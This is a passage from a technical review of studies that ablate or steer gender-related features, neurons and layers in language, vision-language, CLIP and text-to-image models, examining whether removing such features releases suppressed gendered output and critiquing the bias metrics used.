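The most direct test of the suppressor hypothesis would be to ablate a candidate feature, let the model write, and count the gendered words. No published study appears to have done this with a feature proposed as a suppressor of gendered output. The closest finding is that female associations fade in the late layers of some vision-language models when a picture doesn't show the person's gender. Marin-Llobet and colleagues then removed a gender direction at layer 16 of Qwen2-VL, where the female signal peaks. They note that this tests whether the signal matters for the output. It is still unknown which attention heads, MLPs or directions weaken the signal in later layers.

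Several other studies have removed gender-related features or neurons, mostly to reduce bias. If one of the removed parts was a suppressor, gendered output could rise unexpectedly. Whether that rise appears depends on what else the researchers removed at the same time and which answers the model could give.

### Removing many SAE features from Gemma 2

Shan and Mueller asked whether a model can lose its stereotypes without losing its ability to recognise gender or race. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and existing SAEs for its residual stream. Each prompt lists eight words for the model to label, as in "nurse - Female". In the five tasks, the model assigns a race or a gender to names, and a race, a gender or an education level to jobs. Each of the 41 jobs appears in eight lists, so the gender–job task produces at most 328 answers.

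For each task, they scored the SAE features by attribution to the label's log-probability and by correlation with the demographic label. In every layer, they kept the 100 features with the largest absolute value on each score. They also tested the features in both lists ("intersection") and the attribution features missing from the correlation list ("non-overlap"). The top 100 features accounted for 75–85% of the total attribution in most layers, but only about 30% in the first layer.

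The ablation set all the chosen features to zero at the last token of each name or job. Shan and Mueller describe intervening at every other layer. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers, so this could remove up to 2,100 features at once. Both rankings ignore the sign of the score, so the ablation removed any suppressors of a label along with its generators.

The bias score is the KL divergence of the model's answers from an even split, averaged over jobs. The figures are consistent with base-2 logarithms, which would make the maximum score 1 for two answers. The normal model scored 0.686, about what it would score if it split its answers 94 to 6 for every job. The table shows the score after each ablation.

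| Task used to choose the features | Attribution | Correlation | Intersection | Non-overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of names | 0.644 | 0.656 | 0.688 | 0.638 |
| Gender of jobs | 0.662 | 0.690 | 0.693 | 0.663 |
| Education level of jobs | 0.619 | 0.656 | 0.652 | 0.614 |

Nine of the twelve ablations reduced gender bias and three raised it slightly. The largest reductions came from features chosen for their role in education answers, so much of what the ablations removed was probably not specific to gender. Accuracy on the gender of names stayed between 87.3% and 88.1% in the first two rows, compared with 87.3% without ablation, so a general loss of the ability to recognise gender does not explain the changes in bias.

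The changes are too small to tell us much more. If a model gives the same answer for a job all eight times, changing one of those answers lowers the job's KL by 0.54. Shan and Mueller report this fall for both "CEO" and "supervisor" after removing the attribution features for names. The score for "cook" fell by 0.59, as it would if one answer out of seven changed. These three jobs account for nearly all of the average reduction from 0.686 to 0.644, so the main gender result may reflect only three changed answers out of about 300. The three increases in the table are smaller still, and a single changed answer could produce any of them, so they are not evidence of a release of gendered output.

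The forced choice also limited the experiment, which could detect a change in the balance between "Male" and "Female" but not a rise in the share of gendered text.

Removing the features also made the text less predictable. Removing the attribution features for the gender of jobs raised perplexity by 70.5%. Perplexity measures how poorly another model, here GPT-2 Large, predicts the text. On average, 98.1% of labels were still valid after features for this task were removed, so the damage was mostly to formatting, such as stray punctuation.

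The features with the highest attribution scores had labels that mentioned dates and numbers, technical terms, and programming syntax. Shan and Mueller conclude that the model treats formal language as a sign of competence and associates competence with particular groups. A simpler explanation may be that the prompts require a rigid layout with hyphens and labels in angle brackets, and features for symbols and syntax help the model put any label in the right place. The rise in perplexity fits this explanation. If it is correct, these features affected the gender answers but had little to do with gender.

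A second test used Winogender, a set of 720 sentences in which the model must work out whom a pronoun refers to. In 240 of them, the pronoun goes against the majority gender of the occupation. Removing features for the gender of jobs raised accuracy on these harder sentences from 69.6% to between 78.3% and 79.6%, depending on which features were removed. This change is larger and more convincing than the one on the lists of jobs, and the test is closer to ordinary text.

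But all four sets worked about equally well. Accuracy rose to 78.6% with correlation features and 78.9% with non-overlap features, although the two sets share no features by definition. The improvement may therefore come from something all four ablations have in common, such as the loss of the SAE error, if the runs continued from the reconstruction. Removing random features that are active on the same sentences would have tested this, but the study reports no such control.

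The results also cover only one family of models. In the smaller Gemma 2 2B, removing attribution features reduced gender bias by about 24%, but from a much lower starting score of 0.115. For Llama models, the available SAEs gave attribution scores that were zero or too low to use.

### Prior collapse

Removing some features did raise bias substantially in the education task. Shan and Mueller compared the model's answers with US labour statistics on the education of people in each job. The KL divergence between the two was 1.692 for the normal model. Removing the attribution features for education raised it to 2.969, while removing the correlation features lowered it to 1.172.

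They call the increase "prior collapse" because the model began to give one answer almost regardless of the job. For teachers, it normally chose a bachelor's degree 75% of the time and a master's 25%, but after the ablation it always chose a bachelor's. For counselors, the share of bachelor's answers rose from 25% to 86%. For developers, the model had chosen a master's 12% of the time, but after the ablation it always chose a bachelor's.

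A suppressor could have caused this release of "Bachelor", but it is more likely that the model fell back on a prior. Answers to different jobs became more alike, as expected if the model had lost information about which job it was labelling. The selection method also favours this outcome, because where the model's normal answer was "Master", the attribution score would have picked out the features that supported "Master". Removing those features makes "Bachelor" more likely even if nothing had been suppressing it. "High school" also appeared in 14% of the answers for counselors, where it had been absent before. A suppressor of "Bachelor" would not explain that, though it was probably only one answer.

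It is unclear what the prior is. Shan and Mueller suggest that the model returned to the most common category in its training data, but they did not measure how common each category is. Across all jobs, the normal model chose an associate degree most often (40.5%), ahead of a bachelor's (31.1%). It could still treat a bachelor's as the default for a job it can't identify. Giving the model made-up job titles would test this. Fallback would be enough to explain the collapse if the model answered "Bachelor" for nearly all of them, but would explain only part of it if the model did so for half.

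The study's largest increase on a profession task was for race. Removing the intersection features for race and names raised the KL for race and jobs from 0.910 to 1.784, where the maximum is 2. For nearly every job, the model was choosing a single race. KL alone can't show whether this was the same race each time, which would point to fallback, or a different one for different jobs, which would mean that stereotypes had become stronger. Averages can also hide opposite effects. Removing the attribution features for race and names lowered the KL for engineers by 1.27 and raised it for janitors by 0.36.

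The same paper also comes close to describing suppressors. In a reversed format, the model writes the label first, as in "Female - nurse". Removing attribution features for race in this format made the output more regular but preserved or even amplified biased associations. Shan and Mueller infer that the features "were constraining stereotypical predictions". However, accuracy on names also fell substantially. If the model had lost evidence and was guessing, one would expect both lower accuracy and more bias.

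For gender, the reversed format gives mixed results. In one passage, the researchers report that ablations consistently reduced gender bias, with some loss of accuracy. In another, they report that removing the features for the gender of jobs raised gender bias while lowering education bias. This would be the study's clearest release of gender stereotypes, but they don't report how large the increase was. The result is even harder to interpret because, in this format, they removed the features at the label itself, after the model had already chosen it, so any effect on gender would have to appear in the labels on later lines.

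Speech translation provides better evidence that fallback can release gendered words. When a model translates speech into a language that marks gender, it may have to choose between masculine and feminine forms of the same term. *The Unheard Alternative* (2025) identified the parts of the audio that most favoured a feminine form over the masculine one. Hiding the top 5% of these made the model switch to the masculine in over 70% of the terms it still translated. The study suggests that the masculine may be a default that needs no particular cue. If so, there would be no cue to hide that could push the model towards the feminine.

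The researchers changed only the input, so a suppressor is not needed to explain this release. The result also suggests that ablating a "female voice" feature would point to a suppressor of masculine words only if it increased those words more than hiding the audio does.

### When stereotypes and facts share neurons

Removing a gender feature could also release gendered words that are accurate. The prompt "The woman is nice, isn't" calls for "she" because of what "woman" means, whereas "The nurse is nice, isn't" calls for "she" only by stereotype. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 91,490 prompts that separates these cases, and uses 6,992 of the prompts to study Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 7B.

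They began by looking for circuits, which are sets of connections inside a model that are enough to reproduce a behaviour. To score the connection from component $u$ to component $v$, they used

$$s_{uv} = (\tilde a_u - a_u)\cdot \bar g_v$$

Here $a_u$ is the output of $u$ on the normal prompt and $\tilde a_u$ is its output on an altered one. The gradient $\bar g_v$ describes how the quantity being explained changes with $v$, averaged over five points between the two prompts. Veloso and Schütze then kept the smallest circuit that recovered at least 80% of the model's behaviour.

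Circuits for stereotypes also handled facts, and vice versa. The circuit for predicting "male" or "female" from a stereotyped noun fully reproduced the model's performance at predicting them from a pronoun. Some of this overlap may come from steps that have little to do with gender, such as recognising what kind of word the sentence needs. Circuits for predicting "male" or "female" transferred better to other tasks with those answers (77.2% of performance on average) than to tasks with pronoun answers (72.9%), but the difference is small, so the shared part probably includes gender.

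Ablating neurons gave stronger evidence that stereotyped and factual gender are entangled. When Veloso and Schütze removed the neurons most relevant to stereotyped predictions, the models became much worse at predicting factual gender. They also found that a bias benchmark can hide this loss, because some measures improve when a model stops producing gendered words at all.

Suppose "she" has a probability of 0.60 after a sentence about a nurse and "he" has 0.20. An ablation reduces these to 0.06 and 0.02. The gap shrinks from 0.40 to 0.04, which makes the model appear almost neutral, but "she" is still three times as likely as "he", and both pronouns have lost most of their probability to other words. If the ablation had instead released gendered output by raising both pronouns by the same factor, the model would have appeared more biased because the gap would have grown, even though the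 balance between the pronouns had not changed.

GKnow reduces this problem by reporting the expected gendered word, the opposite one and a third word separately. The third word is "they" for pronouns and "person" for the "male" or "female" questions. If an ablation makes "they" less likely and raises "she" and "he" in proportion, competition is a likely cause. But because GKnow measures probabilities, the same result could come from removing a generator for "they" or from removing a feature that suppressed both "she" and "he". StereoSet, an older benchmark that Veloso and Schütze also use, has an unrelated word as the third option. That is closer to the comparison a suppressor test needs, but they use only 104 of its sentences.

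This design is mainly useful for testing whether an ablation affects only stereotypes, and ablating these neurons did not affect only stereotypes. The same comparison would be useful for a suspected suppressor. If removing a feature makes "she" more likely by the same amount after "nurse" and "woman", the feature acts on female words in general. An increase only after "nurse" would suggest that the feature had been limiting the stereotype or that it encoded that the nurse's gender is unknown.

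### Masking feminine, masculine and neutral neurons

In *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models*, You, Nikeghbal and Diesner (2026) looked for MLP neurons associated with feminine, masculine or gender-neutral text in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They then switched off some of the neurons and had the models rewrite whole sentences in each of the three forms.

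The selection used only activations. One of its three measures is the standardised difference in mean activation between texts of gender $g$ and all other texts:

$$d_g = \frac{\mu_g - \mu_{\neg g}}{\sqrt{(\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_{\neg g}^2)/2}}$$

The other two compare how often the neuron activates positively and the size of the difference in means relative to the mean on the other texts. A neuron counts as feminine if its combined score is highest for feminine text and passes a threshold. Most of the neurons this method found were in the first one to three layers, with a small rise in the later layers.

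Like other activation scores, these can't separate generators from suppressors. The MLP neurons in these models can also have negative activations, unlike standard SAE features. The same neuron can therefore push towards "she" at one token and away from it at another, so masking it has opposite effects at the two tokens.

When the target was feminine, You and colleagues masked the masculine and neutral neurons and kept the feminine ones. They did the equivalent for the other two targets. The outcome was the share of words that belong to each category,

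$$R_g = \frac{c_g}{w_{\text{total}}}$$

where $c_g$ is the number of words from category $g$ and $w_{\text{total}}$ is the length of the text. This share can rise without any additional gendered words. Two feminine words make up 10% of a 20-word sentence but 12.5% of a 16-word one. The researchers guard against this by also reporting the average number of gendered terms.

They count an intervention as successful if the target category stays level or rises while the other two fall. This criterion assumes that neurons promote the kind of words they respond to. If masking the masculine neurons made "he" more common, the method would have picked the wrong neurons by this criterion. But the result would also be a release of gendered output, and the masked neurons might include suppressors of "he". To find out, a researcher would need to mask them in smaller groups and check whether masking each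 group makes "he" more or less common.

According to You and colleagues, their method of choosing neurons gives more precise control than two earlier methods, with less leakage into non-target categories. One earlier method chooses neurons whose activity is concentrated on one category, and the other chooses the most active neurons for each category after removing overlaps. A release of this kind would appear as leakage, but leakage alone does not show that a suppressor was involved. If masking masculine neurons produces more neutral words, the likely reason is that masculine words no longer compete with "they".

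The experiment masks neurons for the other two categories so that the target has less competition. We would therefore expect feminine words to increase after masking masculine and neutral neurons, even if all of those neurons were generators. The experiment is better at ruling out broad damage, because people rated whether the rewritten sentences kept their meaning and had the intended gender, so broken text would have stood out. The prompt also names the target form, so the experiment tests gender on request. A neuron that affects how well a model follows the instruction "use feminine words" may have little effect on whether the model genders a nurse without being asked to.

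### Replacing activations in vision-language models

Zero ablation can push a model into states that no input would produce. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, largely avoid this by replacing activations with those from a similar prompt. They studied six VLMs from three families and two further models, using photographs of people that annotators had labeled by occupation or gender. For each photograph, they asked a question such as "Is there a female nurse in the photo?" and then repeated it with the gender reversed.

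During the run with the reversed gender, they replaced the activations of one layer with a mixture,

$$A = \alpha A_0 + (1 - \alpha) A_1$$

where $A_0$ comes from the question with the correct gender and $A_1$ from the one with the wrong gender. They set $\alpha$ to 0.4. The mixture stayed very close to normal activations, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9984, where 1 means the same direction. Activations outside the normal range are therefore an unlikely cause of the effects.

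A layer's indirect effect is the change caused by replacing that layer. The direct effect is the rest of the total effect of reversing the gender, and it covers all other routes through the model. (These terms differ from the direct and indirect effects of a feature on the logits.) In the language part of the VLMs, deeper layers usually had larger indirect effects.

In a few cases, the two parts had opposite signs. For the last language layer of LLaVA-1.5 13B, the total effect was −0.148 and the indirect effect was −0.165, so the direct effect was +0.017. Zhao and colleagues attribute the positive remainder to arithmetic. The two parts must add up to the total, so when one is larger in magnitude than the total, the other must have the opposite sign. They reject the interpretation that other parts of the model were counteracting the change, which would resemble suppression.

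One of their checks supports using logits. When they measured the outcome as the probability of "yes", every layer appeared to have the same effect because the probabilities had saturated. Differences between layers appeared only when they used the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits. The logit difference still can't show whether an intervention raised "yes" or lowered "no", so competition between the two answers remains possible.

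The researchers also tested whether the layers with the largest indirect effects are the best places to change a model's bias. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, they scaled down the MLP weights of six layers, one at a time, and measured the average probability of "yes" when the question named the wrong gender. This probability was 0.326 with unchanged weights. Scaling the weights to 70% raised it by only 0.003 for language layer 16, which had the second-largest indirect effect, but by 0.160 to 0.183 for the vision layers, which had smaller indirect effects. Across the six layers, the correlation between indirect effect and change in probability was 0.33.

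If those increases are real, weakening the vision layers produced a release, because it made the model more likely to say that a man was a woman or the reverse. A loss of visual evidence would explain this without a suppressor, since the model would have less visual information for rejecting the wrong gender. Zhao and colleagues treat a higher score as less bias, and they warn that damaged vision layers might have inflated it by making the model answer "no" by default. But under their definition, more "no" answers would lower the score.

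A more serious problem is that the score for the last vision layer rose by 0.161 whether the researchers scaled the weights to 50%, 70% or 90%. They suspect that the intervention never reached that layer's output, but in that case the score should not have changed. The constant rise suggests that the normal and altered runs differed in some other way, and the same offset could be present in the results for the other layers.

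The study therefore gives little evidence about which layers restrain gendered answers. It also replaces or weakens whole layers, each of which may contain many generators and suppressors. In InstructBLIP 7B, the language layers had larger effects than the vision layers when the question named an occupation, but smaller effects when it didn't, so a component that appears to suppress gendered output under one prompt may not do so under another.

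### Gender features in attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows the features that contributed to one prediction, with estimates of how strongly they affected each other and the output. An informal blog post, *Micro-experiment*, used a public tool to make these graphs for two prompts in Gemma 2 2B. After "John was a young", the most likely words were "man", "boy", "lad" and "child". After "Mary was a young", they were "woman", "girl", "lady" and "mother". Many of the most important features in the graphs were related to gender.

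These graphs are a quick way to find features worth ablating, such as one that is active on "Mary" and has a negative estimated effect on "woman". But they give only estimates for two sentences, with no ablation to confirm them, so they don't rule out any of the rival explanations. Both prompts also make the gender clear. A feature that normally restrains a guess about gender would probably not be active after "Mary", so a prompt such as "The nurse was a young" would be a better place to look for it.

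*Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) uses a more systematic procedure with SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. It selects features by how differently they respond in stereotyped contexts, describes them in a separate step, and then measures their effects by ablation. Separating these steps is sensible because, as the study notes, a feature that responds to a demographic group may play no part in stereotyping.

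The descriptions could still mislead anyone looking for suppressors. The study gives each feature a "lexical anchor", which is the word whose output vector is most similar to the feature's decoder direction:

$$\text{anchor}(i) = \arg\max_t \, \cos(d_i, u_t)$$

The anchor, like the output score of Arad and colleagues, reflects only the words a feature promotes, so the anchor of a direct suppressor of "she" may have no connection to gender. Recording the least similar word as well would take almost no extra computation and would show which features are worth ablating as possible suppressors.

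## Removing gender features in classifiers, retrieval and image generation

Much of the work on gender features in SAEs is on class labels, rankings of photographs or generated images rather than generated text. The researchers remove gender features because they consider them a source of bias. A change in the outcome can show that a feature matters, but most of the measures record only the balance between men and women, which can shift because one side fell or the other rose.

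### SHIFT and the profession classifier

Marks and colleagues used their feature scores in a method called SHIFT (Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), which removes an unwanted cue from a classifier. They tested it on short biographies of nurses and professors. In the training data all the nurses were women and all the professors were men, so a classifier could learn gender instead of profession. The classifier was a linear probe trained on fourth-layer activations from Pythia-70M, a small language model, averaged over all the tokens in a biography.

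SHIFT ranks SAE features by their estimated effect on the classifier. A person then examines the high-ranking features and picks out those unrelated to the task, in this case the gender features. The researchers set these features to zero and can then retrain the probe. On biographies in which gender did not predict profession, the original classifier was right 63% of the time. After SHIFT and retraining, it was right 93% of the time, as good as a probe trained on balanced data.

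SHIFT removed 55 features in this experiment. Ten of them came from an SAE placed directly after the embedding, the step that gives each token its starting vector. No layer has combined the words at that point, so a feature there can depend only on the token itself. A replication removed the ten and the other 45 separately, without retraining the probe:

| Features removed | Accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
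|---|---|---|
| All 55 | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| The 10 after the embedding | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| The other 45 | 84.0% | 58.5% |

Removing all 55 features gained 25.5 points, and removing only the ten embedding features gained 22.6. Removing only the other 45 gained 21 points but left the classifier much worse on its worst group (a group is a combination of gender and profession, such as male nurses). These gains overlap heavily, probably because the later features mostly pass on information from the same words.

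The task can be done without an SAE. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biased training biographies, then training a probe on the first layer, gave 93.7% accuracy, and 89.2% on the worst group. SHIFT's success therefore shows that SAEs have features for gendered words, which a person can recognise and remove, but it is weak evidence that SAEs isolate a more abstract concept of gender.

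Removing a "she" feature right after the embedding is close to deleting the word from the text. If the model then wrote "he" more often, the loss of that evidence would be enough to explain it.

The classifier can't reveal a suppressor either. It has a single score, high for one profession and low for the other, so lowering "nurse" is the same as raising "professor". A better test would use the same 55 features but let Pythia continue the biographies. Researchers could then remove the features one at a time and compare the logit of "she" with those of unrelated words.

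*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* removes features for blond hair, rather than gender, to improve CLIP's classification of gender. If CLIP treats blond hair as a sign of a woman, removing these features should make it more likely to label a blond man "male". The features would then look like suppressors of "male", though they may only have increased the image's similarity to "female". Measuring the image's similarity to "male", "female" and an unrelated description separately would distinguish these cases. The paper's steerability score would not, because it squares each change in probability and so loses the sign.

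### What skew measures

In image search, CLIP compares a query such as "a photo of a CEO" with every photograph in a collection and returns the closest matches. The usual measure of bias is MaxSkew, which compares each group's share of the top $k$ results, $p_k(g)$, with its share of the collection, $p(g)$:

$$\text{MaxSkew@}k = \max_g\, \ln \frac{p_k(g)}{p(g)}$$

If half the people in a collection are men and 350 of the top 500 results show men, MaxSkew is ln(0.7/0.5), or 0.34. It is also 0.34 if 350 of the results show women, so it does not indicate which gender is overrepresented. Neither does the KL divergence between the gender distributions in the collection and the results, which many of these studies also report.

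Because the list of retrieved images has a fixed length, each photograph of a man that drops out is replaced by another image. Suppose the query's average similarity is 0.25 to photographs of men and 0.22 to photographs of women. One ablation lowers the figure for men to 0.22, and another raises the figure for women to 0.25. Both could produce the same balanced list, but only the second raised a score that the feature might have been suppressing.

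The scores themselves are easy to obtain. When the SAE sits on CLIP's final image embedding $x$, there are no later layers, so the first-order formula for ablation becomes exact. For a query embedding $q$, removing feature $i$ from the image changes the dot product by

$$q \cdot (x - f_i d_i) - q \cdot x = -f_i\,(q \cdot d_i)$$

CLIP divides the dot product of the image and text embeddings by their lengths. Removing a feature often shortens the image embedding, which can raise its similarity to many queries, much as the final scale factor can raise logits in a language model. Researchers should therefore report the change in the dot product before this division, separately for photographs of men and of women.

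Even a rise in the women's scores would be weaker evidence of release than a rise in the logit of "she". A "man" feature normally lowers the match between a photograph of a man and the query "a photo of a woman". Removing the feature improves the match because CLIP's representation of the image then contains less evidence that the person is a man, not because the feature had been suppressing an output that labelled him a woman.

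### "Social neurons" in CLIP

An, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, train SAEs on the last layer of CLIP's image encoder, its text encoder or both. A feature qualifies as a "social neuron" for a group if it is active on at least 90% of that group's examples and on fewer than 90% of every other group's. For each group they take the qualifying feature with the highest average activation and set it to zero. They then mix the SAE's output $\hat v$ with the original state $v$:

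$$v' = \alpha\,\hat v + (1-\alpha)\,v$$

Substituting the reconstruction without feature $i$ for $\hat v$ gives

$$v' = v - \alpha f_i d_i - \alpha e$$

where $e$ is the SAE error. The method therefore removes part of the error along with part of the feature. Removing random features shows roughly how much of the result comes from the error, because a random feature is usually off. The table gives the gender MaxSkew, multiplied by 100, for the image encoder:

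| | Random features | Gender features | Age features | Race features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 0.6$ | 14.1 | 13.9 | 13.8 | 14.0 |
| $\alpha = 1$ | 10.6 | 10.5 | 9.2 | 11.3 |

The comparable score with no reconstruction was 18.8, so almost all of the improvement occurred whether or not the gender features were removed. Removing age features reduced gender skew more than removing gender features did. An and colleagues attribute this to 40% of the age features also being skewed by gender. Removing race features left gender skew slightly worse than removing random features did. Removing the targeted features had a clearer effect on age and race bias. Removing age features at full strength gave an age skew of 72.7, compared with 90.1 for random features.

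Full reconstruction also cut CLIP's accuracy on an easy ten-class image test from 99.5% to 59.1%. A ranking that no longer depends on the query has almost no skew in a balanced collection, so a lower skew score can mean a worse search engine. An and colleagues chose $\alpha = 0.6$ for their main experiments, and accuracy at that setting was still 97.5%.

The text-encoder method worked better with the smaller of two CLIP models. On queries about stereotypes, it lowered MaxSkew from 32.5 to 8.1. In a test at different strengths, MaxSkew fell from 16.7 to 7.1 at $\alpha = 0.6$ but rose again to 13.2 at $\alpha = 1$. The results may have passed an even balance and become skewed the other way, or damage from the removal may have changed the ranking, and MaxSkew alone can't distinguish between these explanations. With the larger CLIP model, the text-encoder method raised MaxSkew on queries about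 activities from 23.2 to 26.9.

An and colleagues also applied the method to InternVL2, a VLM that answers questions. On questions about gender that could not be answered from the picture, the share of correct answers, such as "cannot be determined", rose from 83.8% to 86.7% at $\alpha = 0.6$. Releasing gendered guesses would normally have lowered this share. They also compared how often the model answered "yes" to questions about skills, traits and jobs for men and for women, and found 40–50% fewer questions with a significant difference. But answering "yes" to a question about multitasking is not gendered output, and the difference can shrink through a change in the rate for either gender.

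Forcing all the selected features to negative values was far more destructive than zeroing them. InternVL2's score on a test of visual perception fell from 1,647 to 524 even at $\alpha = 0.2$.

To use this design to look for a suppressor, researchers would have to keep the SAE error, remove one active feature and report men's and women's similarity scores separately. They could let InternVL2 describe the picture freely and measure the logit of "woman".

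### When ablation increased skew

Bărbălau and colleagues keep the reconstruction error in their ablation, so imperfect reconstruction can't account for their results. They choose 16 features of an SAE on CLIP's image embeddings by one of three methods. The first uses the weights of a linear probe for gender. The second uses a feature's correlation with the image's CLIP similarity to prompts such as "a photo of a male". The third, Stylist, takes a feature's values before the SAE's activation function and measures how far apart their distributions are for men and for women.

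They compare ablation with their own method, Select-and-Project. It combines the encoder weights $E_S$ of the chosen features into a single gender axis $a = E_S w$, where $w$ comes from a classifier trained to predict gender from those features. It then removes whatever lies along that axis:

$$x' = x - \frac{a \cdot x}{a \cdot a}\,a$$

| Method | CelebA, MaxSkew | CelebA, hair-colour score | FairFace, MaxSkew |
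|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.294 | 0.755 | 0.334 |
| Ablation, features chosen by probe | 0.574 | 0.521 | 0.225 |
| Ablation, features chosen by Stylist | 0.263 | 0.528 | not reported |
| Select-and-Project | 0.261 | 0.752 | 0.204 |

CelebA and FairFace are collections of face photographs. The hair-colour score measures how well CLIP can still recognise hair colour in the group where it does worst. A score of 0.5 is chance level.

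Ablating the probe's features nearly doubled the skew on CelebA but reduced it by a third on FairFace. The CelebA result is the closest to a release in this group of studies, and its size gives a clue to its direction. An and colleagues count 58% women in CelebA. If the test images had the same balance, a list made up entirely of women would have a skew of only ln(1/0.58), or 0.54, so the average of 0.574 after ablation would be possible only if at least some of the lists contained too many men.

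This does not mean the removed features were suppressors of men. After the ablation, CLIP could barely recognise hair colour in the worst group, so the features carried much more than gender. Bărbălau and colleagues describe such features as composites, for example "human + male", which include traits like hair and eyes. But damage alone doesn't determine whether the skew rises or falls, because ablating the Stylist features harmed the hair-colour score almost as much and slightly reduced the skew. The increase in skew was also unstable, with an interval of ±0.179 around the mean of 0.574.

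Select-and-Project avoids most of the damage because the classifier gives "human + male" and "human + female" opposite weights, so the shared "human" part largely cancels out. Without this weighting, projection along the encoder directions reduced the KL divergence on CelebA further, from 0.114 to 0.035, but made hair-colour recognition worse. Ablating the same Stylist features reduced the divergence only to 0.061.

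Projection does not always reduce skew either. It raised MaxSkew on FairFace from 0.334 to 0.561 when it used the encoder weights of features chosen by CLIP similarity. It is also unsuitable for testing a suppressor, because it removes the male and female ends of the axis together and acts even on images where the chosen features are off. The unexplained rise on CelebA is worth investigating. Ablating the 16 features one at a time, and recording $-f_i\,(q \cdot d_i)$ for men and for women, would show which scores changed and which features were responsible.

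### Reweighting the features of a query

Guimard, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *SEM* (short for Sparse Embedding Modulation), change the query and leave the photographs alone. They score each SAE feature of CLIP's text embedding for content and for bias. The content score $S^{\text{con}}_j$ is the share of 328 varied neutral prompts on which feature $j$ is less active than on the query. The bias score $S^{\text{bias}}_j$ is high if the feature is more active on prompts about one gender than on both the neutral prompts and the prompts about the other gender. The feature's new activation is

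$$h'_j = M_j h_j + (1-M_j)\,m_j, \qquad M_j = (1 + S^{\text{con}}_j - S^{\text{bias}}_j)^2$$

with $m_j$ the median activation on neutral prompts. A feature with a content score of 0.2 and a bias score of 0.9 keeps only 9% of its activation and moves most of the way to the neutral value. With the scores reversed, $M_j$ is 2.89 and the method amplifies the feature's departure from neutral.

The table shows gender MaxSkew for queries about stereotypes, such as "a photo of a criminal". The projection method removes a gender direction from the text embedding without using an SAE.

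| Photographs and CLIP model | No change | SEM with gender prompts | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace, ViT-B/16 | 0.346 | 0.277 | 0.521 |
| FairFace, ViT-L/14 | 0.326 | 0.298 | 0.164 |
| UTKFace, ViT-B/16 | 0.321 | 0.320 | 0.387 |
| UTKFace, ViT-L/14 | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.220 |
| CelebA, ViT-B/16 | 0.555 | 0.496 | 0.382 |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 0.536 | 0.481 | 0.355 |

SEM was the more consistent method, but projection did much better in three of the six settings. SEM slightly increased skew for UTKFace with the larger CLIP model. A version that uses no gender prompts did worse on searches for hair colour in CelebA, where MaxSkew with the larger model rose from 0.359 to 0.458.

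SEM weakens some features and strengthens others, so none of these changes is the effect of removal alone. Guimard and colleagues also tested a version that only weakens features, with $M_j = (1 - S^{\text{bias}}_j)^2$. It reduced MaxSkew from 0.555 to 0.334 on CelebA with the smaller model, but raised it from 0.326 to 0.343 on FairFace with the larger model. This version still changes many features at once, so the small rise can't be traced to any single feature.

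Another experiment with SEM suggests a more useful measurement. In the unmodified CLIP, embeddings of neutral prompts such as "a photo of a doctor" overlapped with those of male doctors. After SEM, the neutral, male and female versions formed one cluster. To see the direction of this change, one could remove a single feature from the neutral prompt and compare the result with the original embeddings of "a male doctor", "a female doctor" and an unrelated prompt. If the neutral prompt moved closer to "a female doctor" without becoming less similar to "a male doctor", that would at least rule out a simple weakening of the male association.

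### Image-dominant and text-dominant features

Some parts of CLIP's shared space respond more to images than to texts, and others respond more to texts. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, score each dimension $d$ of the embedding by

$$R(d) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{|x_{i,d}|}{|x_{i,d}| + |t_{i,d}|}$$

where $x_i$ and $t_i$ are the embeddings of a photograph and its caption. Dimensions more than one standard deviation above the average count as image-dominant, and those equally far below it as text-dominant. They call these dimensions features, but most of their removal experiments set CLIP's own output dimensions to zero, not SAE features.

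Removing dimensions by group lowered accuracy slightly more than removing random ones. Removing 426 image-dominant dimensions lowered image classification accuracy from 77.6% to 75.0%, while removing 426 random ones lowered it to 75.7%. For text, removing 554 text-dominant dimensions lowered accuracy from 71.3% to 68.3%, while removing random ones lowered it to 69.3%. Yan and colleagues report that editing features by group can also reduce bias in gender classification.

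Which group a feature belongs to matters for a gender classifier that reads only images. It matters less for a search, because setting dimension $d$ to zero in either the query or the photograph removes the same term, $q_d x_d$, from the dot product. Embedding dimensions can be negative, so a dimension has no fixed role as a suppressor or generator. A first step would be to report the sign of $q_d x_d$ separately for men and women.

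### Generated pictures

Image generation is closer to the original question because the model has an output of its own. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder*, present a method called SAE Debias for Stable Diffusion, a family of models that draw pictures from text. They train an SAE on the model's text encoder, using biographies labelled by profession and gender. For each profession $P$ they subtract the average activations on women's biographies from those on men's, and shift the prompt's internal state $z$ by

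$$z' = z + W_{\text{dec}}\,(\gamma\,\Delta h^{(P)}), \qquad \Delta h^{(P)} = \mu^{(P)}_{\text{male}} - \mu^{(P)}_{\text{female}}$$

with $\gamma$ a small negative number. This is steering, not ablation. It weakens features that are stronger for men and strengthens those that are stronger for women, including features that were off.

Their test used prompts of the form "a photo of a person who works as a nurse" for 83 professions, with ten pictures each. A VLM then labelled every person as male or female. The skew is the share of pictures that show the more common gender, averaged over professions:

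$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{83}\sum_P \frac{\max(N_{P,m},\, N_{P,f})}{10}$$

Choosing gender by coin toss would score about 62%, because ten tosses rarely split evenly. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 85.18% before the intervention and 83.49% after it, a difference of 14 pictures out of 830. Wu and colleagues also report a reduction of over 6% for the larger SDXL model, but its picture-quality score fell from 13.79 to 10.25.

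The shift always points from male to female, so it should make pictures of both nurses and plumbers more female. Because the formula uses a maximum, a fall in skew for plumbers and a rise for nurses could nearly cancel, even if the number of women increased in both.

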